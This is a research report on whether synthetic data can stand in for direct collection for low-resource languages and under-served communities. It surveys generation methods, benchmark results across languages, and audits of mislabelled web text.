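# Synthetic data for underrepresented languages and communities: coverage gaps and the case for continued direct data collection

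## What low-resource languages are and how synthetic data is made for them

AI systems that handle language learn mostly from text and speech that developers gather online, where most of the world's 7,000 or so languages hardly appear. In September 2026, an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026), reported a warning from the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026). If a pregnant woman in Malawi says that her waters have broken, a model trained on unrepresentative data could translate her phrase word for word as "thrown away water", which would be useless to a midwife.

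Developers can respond with direct data collection, which means recording speakers, asking them to write or judge examples, or licensing what they have already produced. They can also have a machine produce the missing material. Machine-translated text, generated text and synthesised speech are all synthetic data when developers use them to train or test a model. Synthetic data is attractive because a machine can produce a million sentences in a language for which a project might struggle to find one qualified writer.

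### Many speakers, little data

A language counts as low-resource when there is little digital text, speech or labelled data to train on, however many people speak it. Labelled data means examples to which a person has attached the right answer, such as a transcript or a translation. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 research papers that use the term and found it applied both to languages with few speakers and to languages such as Quechua, which has millions. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) notes that some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers are scarce online, while English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses.

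This is possible because people can speak a language at home every day but study, fill in forms and type messages in another, which leaves almost nothing in the first language for a model to learn from. Several of the papers that Nigatu and colleagues read give this as a reason for the lack of data. In many Indigenous communities, for instance, people now mostly use English and Spanish for technology and chatting.

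Hämäläinen (2021), in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, objects to the label "low-resource", which researchers have applied to Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and even Finnish, a language with its own television, novels and schooling up to the doctorate. Hämäläinen argues that the material exists for languages with millions of speakers, and that researchers should stop complaining and gather it. This is convincing for Finnish, but less so for a language that schools, newspapers and ministries do not use, where there may be plenty of speech to record but little writing to find.

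*Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023) uses "low-resource" for a machine-learning problem and "endangered" for a language whose existence is in some danger. UNESCO grades the danger by how far older generations still pass the language on to younger ones. Many languages are both low-resource and endangered, but endangered languages don't always have the weakest digital support. Nigatu and colleagues note that Cherokee, which is endangered and has around 2,000 speakers, has better digital support than Kalaallisut, which has about 50,000 speakers and is the official language of Greenland.

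When a language has millions of speakers, data is scarce largely because money and organisation are lacking. But for a language as small as Skolt Sami, which Hämäläinen reports has 300 speakers in Finland, the same few people would have to write the data, record it and check whatever a machine produced.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most data. The model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answers slightly more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is already there to check against. What the model learns about a language, including much about the lives of the people who write it, depends on how much of the text is in that language. Synthetic data for this stage has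 to be produced in large quantities.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To turn a pretrained model into an assistant, developers use pairs of instructions and good responses. Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025), who made 9.5 million such examples in English and 13 Indian languages for *UPDESH*, note that crawling the web can enlarge a pretraining set, but developers have to construct a fine-tuning set deliberately. People post news and gossip in Assamese unprompted, for example, but they don't post thousands of requests with good answers.

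### Back-translation

The practice took off in machine translation. Translation systems learn from parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their human translations, which is scarce even where text in a single language is plentiful. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) set out to improve on an English-to-German system trained on 4.2 million sentence pairs. They first trained a system in the opposite direction and used it to translate 3.6 million German sentences into English, which took about a week on one graphics card. They then paired the machine-made English sentences with their human-written German originals and added these pairs to the training data. The English-to-German system gained 2.8 to 3.4 points on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

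Researchers had tried back-translation on older statistical systems, but according to *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), it worked much better on neural ones, especially where data was scarce. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) added hundreds of millions of back-translated sentences to its training data.

A model trained on back-translated data reads synthetic text but learns to write from human text, so bad synthetic input does limited harm. Sennrich and colleagues generated their synthetic English with three setups of increasing quality, which scored 22.3, 25.0 and 28.3 BLEU. The English-to-German systems trained on that text scored 26.0, 26.5 and 26.6.

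Using this method to translate into a low-resource language such as Amharic requires human text in that language, which is scarce. The same paper's "low-resourced" test went the other way, from Turkish into English. Adding 3.2 million human-written English sentences to 320,000 sentence pairs raised scores by 2.7 points on average.

### Four ways of making the data

The most common method today is machine translation from English. It reverses back-translation, so the human-written text is in English and the model being trained learns to write the target language from machine-translated text. Chitale and colleagues made most of their collection this way, using a large model to translate English reasoning and mathematics exercises. They reasoned that arithmetic and logic depend little on language or culture, but judged translation inadequate for tasks that require local context. The method still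 needs the English originals, human-written text in the target language to train the translating model, and speakers who can spot its errors. Some errors are glaring, as when the team had a model produce English-to-Assamese translation exercises and it often wrote Bengali, a larger language with the same script, instead of Assamese. Subtler errors, known as translationese, include borrowed word order, fewer idioms and a narrower vocabulary.

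In free generation, the developer asks a model to write something in the target language on a given topic, without a source text. The method still depends on human material, because the model can draw only on its pretraining data. Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) tested it on six Southeast Asian languages in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*. About 3 per cent of the words in the Indonesian output were missing from an Indonesian dictionary, compared with 84 per cent for Hitu, a very small language of Indonesia, and its dictionary. Native speakers rated the fluency of the Hitu output below 2 on a scale of 1 to 5.

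The team then had one native speaker per language write 40 sentences and five paragraphs, and included three of these in each prompt along with 300 words from a dictionary. The share of stray words in the Hitu texts fell to 6 per cent, but this makes the method look better than it is, because the same dictionary was used to identify stray words. The speakers' ratings are better evidence. They rose to between 2.8 and 3.4, which is a real gain, though the prose is still mediocre. Dictionaries and word lists exist for about 70 per cent of languages, so the method could be used widely. But the team has not yet trained a model on the output, and it could not rely on an AI judge to check the texts, because the judge overrated those in Hitu by 1.2 points on average.

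Grammar books can also be used to make synthetic data. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) describes a system that finds example sentences in linguists' grammars of three tiny languages and makes new sentences by swapping words in them according to rules. The system needs about 200 hand-labelled lines per language and depends on the years of fieldwork behind each grammar.

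In grounded generation, the model writes from a document written by people. Chitale and colleagues took Wikipedia pages in each Indian language and had a model write questions about them and then answers. For cultural material, they worked down through Wikipedia's categories on the culture of India and its states and sampled 26,800 items on subjects such as festivals, cuisine and architecture. The document supplies facts and some natural phrasing that the model might otherwise lack or invent. Because the method depends on existing documents, it leaves behind languages with few Wikipedia articles, such as Kinyarwanda, as one paper in the survey by Nigatu and colleagues observes.

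Synthesised speech is used to train speech recognisers, which learn from recordings paired with transcripts. A text-to-speech model turns written sentences into audio, so each recording comes with its transcript. The method still depends indirectly on human data, because people recorded and transcribed the voices that the model imitates. Somebody also has to supply sentences for the model to read, and where there is little written text, these may themselves be translated or generated.

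A language can have less usable audio than its total hours of recordings suggest. Nigatu and colleagues cite a project on Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, that had 24 hours of audio. Community members told the researchers that it would be inappropriate to use the voices of people who had died, which left 3.46 hours from a single speaker. Any speech a model synthesised from those recordings would carry that one person's pronunciation.

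### What may be missing

Synthetic data can miss at least three different things, and a remedy for one may not help with the others, so saying only that it "misses things" is too vague to test.

Linguistic form covers idiom (as in the Malawian phrase), dialect, and code-switching, which means moving between languages within a conversation or sentence. Sinanta and colleagues observed a dialect mismatch in Javanese. Their dictionary mostly represents the Yogyakarta variety, while their annotator speaks the Arekan dialect. The generated sentences used valid Javanese words that were unfamiliar to the annotator, and they scored lower for fluency than text from a bare prompt. More data from the same dictionary would have made the problem worse.

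Local knowledge is part of a text's content, which fluency and grammar checks don't measure. The World Bank's *The future is Africa* describes a hypothetical AI tool in rural Tanzania that builds a lesson plan around pizza instead of chapati. The Swahili in such a plan could be flawless, and the plan would then pass both checks.

Synthetic data can also miss rare words and situations, which are individually uncommon but together make up much of the data. Inuktitut, for example, builds such long and varied words that many occur only once or a few times even in a large body of text. A generator favours what is probable, so it will skip these cases first, and generating more text does little to help. When Sinanta and colleagues had a model write five-word sentences in Minangkabau from a bare prompt, the share of distinct, valid word sequences fell from 32 per cent after 100 sentences to about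 15 per cent after 1,000. Some repetition is inevitable as any text grows, including human text, so the fall alone proves little. The concern is that rare cases will become rarer still when later models train on such output, an effect researchers call model collapse.

### Communities inside well-resourced languages

Even a language with abundant data can have under-served communities, meaning groups whose speech, writing or circumstances that data barely covers. These may include speakers of a regional dialect, older people, and people whose speech has been altered by a stroke, Parkinson's disease or deafness. English has all of these groups, even though it fills much of the web. The people with the most to contribute can also be the hardest to reach online. According to one of the papers that Nigatu and colleagues read, speakers in Indigenous communities often prize the knowledge of elders,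 who may have the least access to the technology.

Failures of synthetic data are harder to notice for these groups than for Hitu. Anyone with a dictionary can see that a model cannot produce Hitu, but only the people the data was meant to represent notice the failure when a model produces good standard English instead of a dialect, or a clear young voice instead of a slurred one.

### The question for the evidence

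Every method above relies on human material, so it is more useful to ask what synthetic and human data each add when the other is already present than to ask whether synthetic data is "as good as" human data.

Sennrich and colleagues fine-tuned an English-to-German system, already trained on human and back-translated news, on transcripts of TED talks. With German transcripts and machine-made English, the score rose from 25.5 to 26.7. With human text on both sides it rose to 28.4, more than twice the gain. No run used both sets, so the result ranks the two sources but doesn't show whether the synthetic pairs would have added anything to the human ones. A full test needs runs with neither source, each alone, and both. These runs also need to be repeated with different amounts of human data, because a thousand synthetic sentences may help a lot when there are a hundred human ones and not at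 all when there are a million.

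## Which languages current AI tools support, and how well

Languages have very different amounts of human data, and the usual way to sort them comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper puts 2,485 languages into six classes, from 0 (least data) to 5 (most). It bases the classes on the number of labelled datasets that two research catalogues list for each language and the number of Wikipedia pages in that language, which stands in for the amount of unlabelled text.

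| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao |
| 3 | Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

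Seven languages had plenty of data of every kind, while two billion people spoke languages with almost no labelled data.

Joshi and colleagues also checked the classes against a database of grammatical features. Of its 1,139 feature values, 549 appear in languages in classes 0 to 2 but in none of the better-resourced languages, so a system built only on classes 3 to 5 would have no examples of them. The paper illustrates this with a system that matches English sentences to their translations. Its error rate was 60.7 per cent for Amharic and 7.8 per cent for Arabic, another Semitic language, which has none of the neglected features. But Arabic also has far more data, so the comparison can't show that grammar was the cause.

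### How the sorting has changed

The classes predate today's large models, and the measures behind them are dated. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that Wikipedia poorly reflects how much text a language has, and proposes re-sorting languages using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Under the original scheme, Afrikaans is the only African language to reach class 3, and even Swahili ranks lower.

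*BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) sorts languages into four tiers by how many words each has in FineWeb2, a cleaned-up collection drawn from Common Crawl that covers more than 1,000 written languages. "Extreme-low" languages have up to 5 million words, or roughly fifty novels. "Low" languages have between 5 million and 2 billion, and include Chichewa, the everyday language of much of Malawi. "Mid" languages have up to 100 billion, and "high" languages have more than that.

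For languages in the tier below 5 million words, Zamir and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a model. They suggest instead translating the user's question into English, having an English-centred model answer it, and translating the answer back. For Inuktitut, this raised accuracy by about 14 per cent over asking the model directly. The method still needs a decent translation system, and any mistake in translating the question carries through to the answer.

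### How many languages the tools cover

In November 2025 Meta released a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which had never had one before. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest such effort to date. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open model, covers 99 languages, according to VentureBeat's *Meta returns to open source AI with Omnilingual ASR models*.

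Commercial products can support far fewer languages. The model in Microsoft AI's *State of the Art Speech Recognition with MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) covers 25. The number depends a good deal on how many errors a company will accept in a product it releases.

Translation has followed a similar path. Meta's No Language Left Behind handled 200 languages. Its successor, which Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Omnilingual MT* in March 2026, translates from 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200. The team says it understands just over 400 "sufficiently well", up from about 200 for earlier systems.

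It is harder to count the languages that general-purpose chatbots support, because their makers rarely publish a complete list. Anthropic claims in *Multilingual support* that its Claude models work in most languages that use standard Unicode characters, and gives scores for 14 besides English. Zamir and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 languages have enough text online to make a real difference in training a large model.

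To generate synthetic text, a model must be able to write a language, which is often harder than reading it. Alastruey and colleagues tested translation from English into 1,560 languages using the Bible, and found that many existing models could interpret a poorly supported language but produced text that hardly resembled it when asked to write it. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) shows a milder version of the same pattern. Google's Gemini 2.0, by now an old model, sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but translating into African languages was notably harder for the models tested. AI tools can therefore realistically generate training text in far fewer languages than they are advertised as supporting.

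### What "supported" means for speech

Keren and colleagues measure their speech recogniser by character error rate, the share of letters it gets wrong, rather than the more common word error rate. The average is 3.1 per cent for the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed training speech, and 18.0 per cent for the 546 languages with under 10 hours.

At an 18 per cent character error rate, a five-letter word would come out intact only 37 per cent of the time if errors fell at random, though errors tend to cluster, so the real figure is probably higher. Keren and colleagues treat an error rate below 10 per cent as a rough quality threshold. About 95 per cent of languages in the two better-resourced groups meet it, but only 195 of the 546 low-resource languages do. Low-resource languages make up a third of those listed as "supported".

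The type of recording also matters. In one experiment the team trained a version of the recogniser with 32 languages held back for testing. On languages it had been trained on, this version had a character error rate of 2.9 per cent on recordings from MMS, an earlier Meta collection of mainly religious material, and 20.3 per cent on new recordings that the team had commissioned from local partners. The two sets contain different languages, so not all of the difference comes from the kind of speech. Still, a low error rate on scripture readings is weak evidence that a recogniser will accurately transcribe a conversation in a clinic. The type of recording may also explain a strange result in the main tables, where 83 languages of the Amazon basin average 2.0 per cent error and the Indo-European family, which includes English, averages 9.1 per cent.

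VentureBeat reported that the system could potentially extend to more than 5,400 languages, because it can transcribe a language it was not trained on if a user supplies a few recordings with transcripts. In tests on the 32 held-back languages, the average character error was 14.4 per cent with ten examples, compared with 26.3 per cent for the better of two ordinary versions with no examples. This large improvement might well be useful for an oral history archive that nobody can search today. But half of the 32 languages were high-resource ones such as German, with close relatives in the training data, and most of the 5,400 would not have that advantage.

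### Frontier models and the weakest languages

The best models now answer exam-style questions nearly as well in widely spoken languages as in English. Anthropic reports each Claude model's score on Global-MMLU, a translated test of general knowledge, as a percentage of the same model's English score. Even in Yoruba, the weakest of the 14 languages, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5 per cent of its English score. Anthropic's 2025 figures for Yoruba ranged from 46.1 per cent for its weakest model to 78.9 per cent for its best. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable because they use different translations of the test, but a gain of nearly 20 points is too large for that to explain.

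The cheaper models perform worse. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest in the current table, scores 87.0 per cent in Yoruba and 98.1 per cent in Spanish. People in poorer countries are more likely to use a cheaper model, often inside a free app, than the flagship.

Yoruba, however, has tens of millions of speakers, and results differ for less widely spoken languages. More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries built *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense, and its 2026 revision includes results for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the first part, native speakers wrote 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, often about local food, customs or household objects. For the second, they corrected machine translations of 103 English questions chosen to depend as little as possible on culture. Some of the commercial models average over 90 per cent on both parts,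 but in ten languages the best score by any model is below 80 per cent on at least one part.

| Language | Native-written questions (guessing gives 50%) | Translated questions (guessing gives 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Burushaski | 59% | not tested |
| Meitei Manipuri | 63% | not tested |
| Ekpeye | 65% | 33% |
| Sundanese | 70% | not tested |
| Lingala | 72% | 92% |
| Idoma | 75% | 37% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 76% | 95% |
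| Zarma | 79% | not tested |
| Urhobo | 89% | 66% |
| Isoko | 96% | 60% |

In the Nigerian languages Ekpeye and Idoma, even the best model does little better than guess on translated questions, so the problem seems to be the language itself. In Lingala and Malagasy, models do well on translated questions but score about 20 points lower on questions written by local people, which suggests that they lack local knowledge. These comparisons are uncertain because the locally written questions vary in difficulty between languages, and with only 100 of them a score can easily be off by five points. Burushaski's score of 59 per cent is barely distinguishable from the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

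The same project provides a rare direct measure of how well a leading model writes these languages. The organisers had Gemini models draft the translations, and native speakers then changed an average of 24.9 characters per question. In Ekpeye the average was 273.7, so the speakers must have more or less rewritten the text.

Fewer results score English on the same scale as other languages. On *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking test built around African culture and news, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores 97.5 in English and averages 81.9 across ten African languages when given the evidence. Its lowest score is 71.2 in Swahili, which is among the best-resourced of the ten, so the amount of training text can't be the whole explanation. The items may be harder in some languages than others.

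The gap is widest in translation. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models for the language-services firm RWS. Each model translated the same English sentences into each language and back, and a panel of three AI judges scored how much meaning survived, from 0 to 1. Three linguists also scored a sample, and their averages closely tracked the panel's. Averaged over all models, Portuguese scored 0.89 and German 0.88, while Guarani scored 0.31, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29.

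*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) uses a similar method and finds a steeper drop for all but one model. Gemini 3 Flash scores 91.0 out of 100 on high-resource languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones. Qwen3.5, the next best model on the African and South American languages, scores 43.7. On this evidence, only one general model was usable for producing translated training data in these languages in early 2026.

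Burkert and colleagues compared models released from May 2024 to June 2026. Over that period, the average score for the ten lowest-resourced languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for high-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on the low-resource group. The gap is narrowing fast enough to weaken any argument for collecting data that rests only on what models can't do today. The comparison doesn't show whether the gap narrowed because of better training methods, more human data or more synthetic data.

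Burkert and colleagues also asked models to spot grammatical errors. Professional linguists wrote sentences that test rules English doesn't have, such as those for Finnish case endings, and kept the ones that fooled at least two of five mid-range models. The best model judged about 68 per cent of them correctly, and most models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The test was deliberately hard, and the same models do far better on ordinary errors. Their mistakes were mostly to accept ungrammatical sentences, so a developer who uses a model to filter machine-written text should expect subtle errors to remain.

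AI tools also usually cost more to use in less common scripts, because companies charge by the token, the unit of text a model processes, and most systems split these scripts into more tokens. Burkert and colleagues found that, per character, Tigrinya costs up to 3.4 times as much as English with Google's tokeniser, and that Tigrinya and Khmer cost 10 to 13 times as much with those of Mistral and NVIDIA. These ratios only roughly reflect the cost of processing the same document in each language, because characters in different scripts carry different amounts of meaning.

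Most low-resource languages have very little testing. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 out of 15 kinds of task. The 160 languages in Joshi's classes 0 to 2 typically have tests for one to three, mostly translation and classifying texts by sentiment or topic, and there are almost no safety tests for them.

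Many languages also have only one test dataset, so their results can't be checked against another. The paper gives the share of such languages as 36 per cent, but elsewhere counts 48 out of 219, which is 22 per cent. Counting each language in each dataset separately, 56 per cent of the tests are translations from English, which introduces its own biases.

### Gaps inside a language

Every figure so far is an average over the people or texts that a test happened to include. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5 per cent of characters wrong for nine speakers in ten, and 30 per cent wrong for the tenth, whose accent, age or illness makes their speech unfamiliar. The tenth speaker can't use the recogniser, yet its average error is 7.5 per cent, well below the limit that Keren and colleagues use.

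Published averages for multilingual tools seldom show whether a speech recogniser for a small language works as well for an elderly woman as for a young man. Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined report anything about their annotators' backgrounds, such as where they came from. Keren and colleagues note that one widely used source of speech in nearly 700 languages, drawn from Bible recordings, lacks variety in its speakers. Their own commissioned recordings average ten hours per language, which is too little to include many people of each sex, age group and region, let alone people with impaired speech.

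Dialects drop out earlier, when researchers choose what to test. Burkert and colleagues included a language only if it had an accepted standard, settled spelling, little dialect variation and no large gap between its written and spoken forms. They excluded Kurdish because it has two competing standards and two scripts. They tested Arabic as Modern Standard Arabic, which differs a good deal from what people speak at home, so its score is little guide to how well tools work in Moroccan or Iraqi Arabic. These rules make sense for a grammar test, which needs answers that educated speakers agree on, but they also exclude many of the people whom current tools probably serve worst. *Global PIQA* instead let contributors submit a regional variety as a separate entry, which is partly why it has 141 varieties.

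Models can do worse on informal language even within the standard variety. In one set of results in the round-trip paper, the Chinese model GLM-5 scored 86.4 on scientific abstracts and 73.4 on informal text, though Gemini 3 Flash scored almost the same on both. Alastruey and colleagues observe that the big multilingual text collections lean towards formal and religious writing and contain too little dialect and colloquial language.

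None of these counts include sign languages. Speech recognisers take sound and text models take writing, but sign languages are not spoken and have no written form in everyday use. A deaf person in Malawi can type to a chatbot only in what may be a second language, and Meta's 1,600-language recogniser cannot transcribe their signing.

### What predicts coverage

A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to how many AI models exist for it. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share them. Among languages with at least one model, speaker numbers explain about 30 per cent of the variation in model numbers (on logarithmic scales). A language with ten times the speakers has, on average, only about twice as many models. Another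 2,171 languages have none. Occhini and colleagues acknowledge that a model's presence on the site shows only that somebody made an effort, so these counts measure attention, not quality.

Languages with more speakers do not always have better support. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Latin and Old English are better supported than many living languages. In 2013, Microsoft had a translator for Klingon, the invented language from Star Trek, before there was one for Somali or Igbo.

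Some languages with millions of speakers have few models. Nigerian Pidgin has around 85 million speakers and 10 models, Wu Chinese has around 80 million speakers and 10 models, and Chittagonian, in Bangladesh, has around 13 million speakers and 1 model. Their speakers mostly write in English, Mandarin and Bengali respectively, which probably explains much of the neglect, though Occhini and colleagues don't test this.

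Official status seems to matter more. Occhini and colleagues ranked languages by number of models and found that the number fell much faster after rank 116. Nearly all the languages above that point are official languages of a state or an international body.

Researchers report that wealth and infrastructure help predict how AI resources for a language develop, even after accounting for the resources it already has. But smaller languages in rich countries can still lack AI resources. The researchers classify every language in the United States and Australia except English as left behind, whereas several Saami languages in Finland have far more models than their speaker numbers would suggest. They attribute this to the European Union's support for minority languages.

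Web presence is the strongest available predictor, at least of quality. Burkert and colleagues compared their translation scores with each language's share of Common Crawl and found a correlation of 0.86 on a logarithmic scale, so web share accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the 29 languages. The relationship holds both within and outside the Indo-European family, and they note that it fits earlier work by Blasi and colleagues (2022) on unequal performance across languages. The three-quarters figure isn't directly comparable with the 30 per cent for speaker numbers, because the first concerns translation quality in 29 languages and the second concerns the number of models across thousands of languages.

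Maltese is an exception to this pattern. It has about half a million speakers and makes up roughly 0.003 per cent of Common Crawl, yet it scores about 0.74. Guarani, with 6 million speakers and about 0.001 per cent of Common Crawl, scores 0.31. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese benefits from being an official EU language, which brings sustained investment and a supply of carefully translated documents. If they are right, a modest amount of good human text can make up for a language's near-absence from the web.

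## What audits of online text have found

A language's share of the web is the best available predictor of how well AI tools handle it. Data Science for Social Impact, a University of Pretoria laboratory that is building models for 40 African languages, reports in *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) that 0.057 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl are in an African language. Maltese, which has half a million speakers, has about a twentieth of that share. The true African share is probably a little higher, because Common Crawl's labels cover only 28 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages, and pages in the others are mislabelled or unlabelled.

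The laboratory also pooled the best open collections of African text it could find, including FineWeb2 and Wikipedia. It started with about 26.6 million documents and kept 16.5 million after removing duplicates and texts too short to use. These contain 18.6 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of what developers use to pretrain a general-purpose model. They cover 256 languages, and most African languages don't appear at all. Five languages account for two thirds of the tokens, and Afrikaans and Swahili alone account for about half. Another 173 languages have under a million tokens each and together make up 0.1 per cent of the collection. Of those, 86 have fewer than 10,000 tokens each, roughly the length of a long magazine article.

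### Pages with the wrong label

Some of the missing text is already in the archive under the wrong language label. Software labels each page by language, and developers use the labels to select text. If the software labels a Hausa page as Arabic or a Chichewa forum post as English (both are the laboratory's examples), developers who select pages by label will miss it when they build a Hausa or Chichewa corpus.

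*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the labelling tools work on real web pages. The team drew pages from Common Crawl and an older web collection, and more than 80 volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, highlighted the lines written in their own languages. This produced 373,230 lines in 109 languages and dialects. The team ran eight labelling tools on these lines and scored each tool by F1, which falls when a tool misses lines in a language or wrongly assigns other lines to it.

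GlotLID, the tool behind FineWeb2, scored 96.5 out of 100 on clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web lines, counting only languages it covers. None of the eight tools reached 80 on the web lines. These averages are noisy, because a language with a single line counts as much as Uzbek with 43,000, but the drop is too large for noise alone to explain. It is partly because GlotLID's training data for most small languages was almost entirely Bible translations. GlotLID also tends to select religious pages from the web, so a developer who relies on it may get scripture and miss forum posts.

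The Pretoria team reports that the biggest general-purpose models score about 24 points lower than dedicated tools on CommonLID, and concludes that the choice of tool determines how much of a language a developer finds. In the underlying paper, the gap applies only to African languages, where OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6, and it comes from a sample pooled from six test sets, including CommonLID. Another of the six consists of Bible translations, which favours GlotLID. On 76 widely covered languages, the gap is under two points. Few developers would run GPT-5 over billions of pages anyway, since it needs vastly more computing than GlotLID. The dedicated tools' poor performance on web pages is better evidence that text is being missed.

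Nobody knows how much text existing language identification tools miss. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used such tools to choose the pages that volunteers saw, so text that every tool overlooks never reached them. The researchers call this a key limitation, but the alternative was to have speakers of small languages search random web pages for text in their own language. Even with the tools' help, some volunteers ran out of documents to label.

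Wrong labels also fill small collections with text in other languages. Suppose a crawl of a billion pages contains 10,000 in Luganda. GlotLID's average false-positive rate for African languages in these tests was about 0.02 per cent. At that rate, a tool would wrongly label about 200,000 other pages as Luganda. Even a tool that is right about almost every page can therefore produce a Luganda corpus that is mostly in other languages. When the Pretoria team kept only pages on which two tools agreed, a shortlist of 892,000 shrank to 109,062, though some of the rejected pages were probably genuine.

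### The hand audit of 2021

The best-known audit of such collections is *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021). It had 51 volunteers, who between them knew about 70 languages well, check samples from five large public datasets. For each language in a dataset, a volunteer marked each of about 100 random lines as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all (for instance, strings of symbols or product codes). Where a dataset paired sentences with translations, the volunteer also marked wrong translations.

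Of the 205 language samples, 87 were less than half usable and 15 did not contain one correct sentence. The results look much better when larger languages count for more:

| Dataset | What it holds | Correct, every language counted equally | Correct, languages weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMatrix | Sentence pairs from Wikipedia | 24% | 51% |
| CCAligned | Sentence pairs from Common Crawl | 29% | 54% |
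| mC4 | Text in single languages | 72% | 93% |
| ParaCrawl | Sentence pairs, mostly European | 76% | 83% |
| OSCAR | Text in single languages | 87% | 99% |

This difference helps explain why few people had noticed the problem. More than 63 per cent of the sentences in mC4 are in its eight largest languages, all of which have nearly perfect data, and developers had mostly tested their datasets on large languages.

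Much of the text labelled Shona in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, a related language, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. The labelling tool did not cover Kinyarwanda or Twi, so it gave the text the label of the most similar language it did cover. In JW300, a sixth dataset whose labels the team examined, 48 of 417 language codes stood for sign languages, but the text under them was mostly English or Spanish. The "Zambian Sign Language" data paired English sentences with copies of themselves.

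These percentages are rough because each line had one rater, the team deliberately over-sampled the smallest languages, and volunteers who didn't know the language sometimes worked from dictionaries. When non-speakers re-marked part of CCAligned, their judgements of whether a sentence was correct matched those of speakers 79 per cent of the time. Overestimates of quality may matter more than underestimates. Raters were told to be forgiving and had no category for sentences that were in the right language but unnatural or in the wrong dialect, so they would have marked translationese as correct.

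When the team filtered the worst parts of CCAligned more strictly with a better labelling model, the correct share of the Lingala data rose from 8 to 80 per cent and of the Oromo data from 2 to 33 per cent. But the filter also discarded half of the genuine sentences, and the remaining data contained about 3,000 sentences in Lingala and 1,000 in Oromo.

### What newer collections changed

Developers have since improved the process a good deal. FineWeb2 sets a separate confidence threshold for each language's labels, applies quality filters and removes near-duplicates within each language, according to *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of the collection's Slovak part. People have also looked at more of the output. *FineWeb2* (2025) acknowledges nine people who inspected the data in their native languages, as well as contributors to a community annotation project, but the collection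 covers more than 1,000 languages.

*HPLT 3.0* (2025), which presents another large collection, reports inspecting samples by hand over several releases, but still calls judging quality across hundreds of languages "an impossible proposition". It found that in lower-resource languages it is often harder to separate the main text from menus and advertisements, and to tell closely related languages apart. The Slovak audit says that the older multilingual web collections share FineWeb2's design and are also prone to labelling errors. Its remedy is to have an AI agent write automatic tests for a corpus, based on rules from people who know the language.

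The 2021 error rates are too old to describe today's training data. None of the later audits listed in the Slovak paper is as broad. They cover one English collection, the non-English Wikipedias, and Lombard, a language of northern Italy.

### Text that machines translated

Kreutzer and colleagues did not estimate how much of the text came from machines, and they named this as an important gap. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) investigated this indirectly in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. They took 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages from Common Crawl, grouped those that were translations of each other, and counted the languages in each group. A high count suggests machine translation, because people rarely pay to have the same sentence translated into eight languages, but a website can do it with a translation plug-in for almost nothing.

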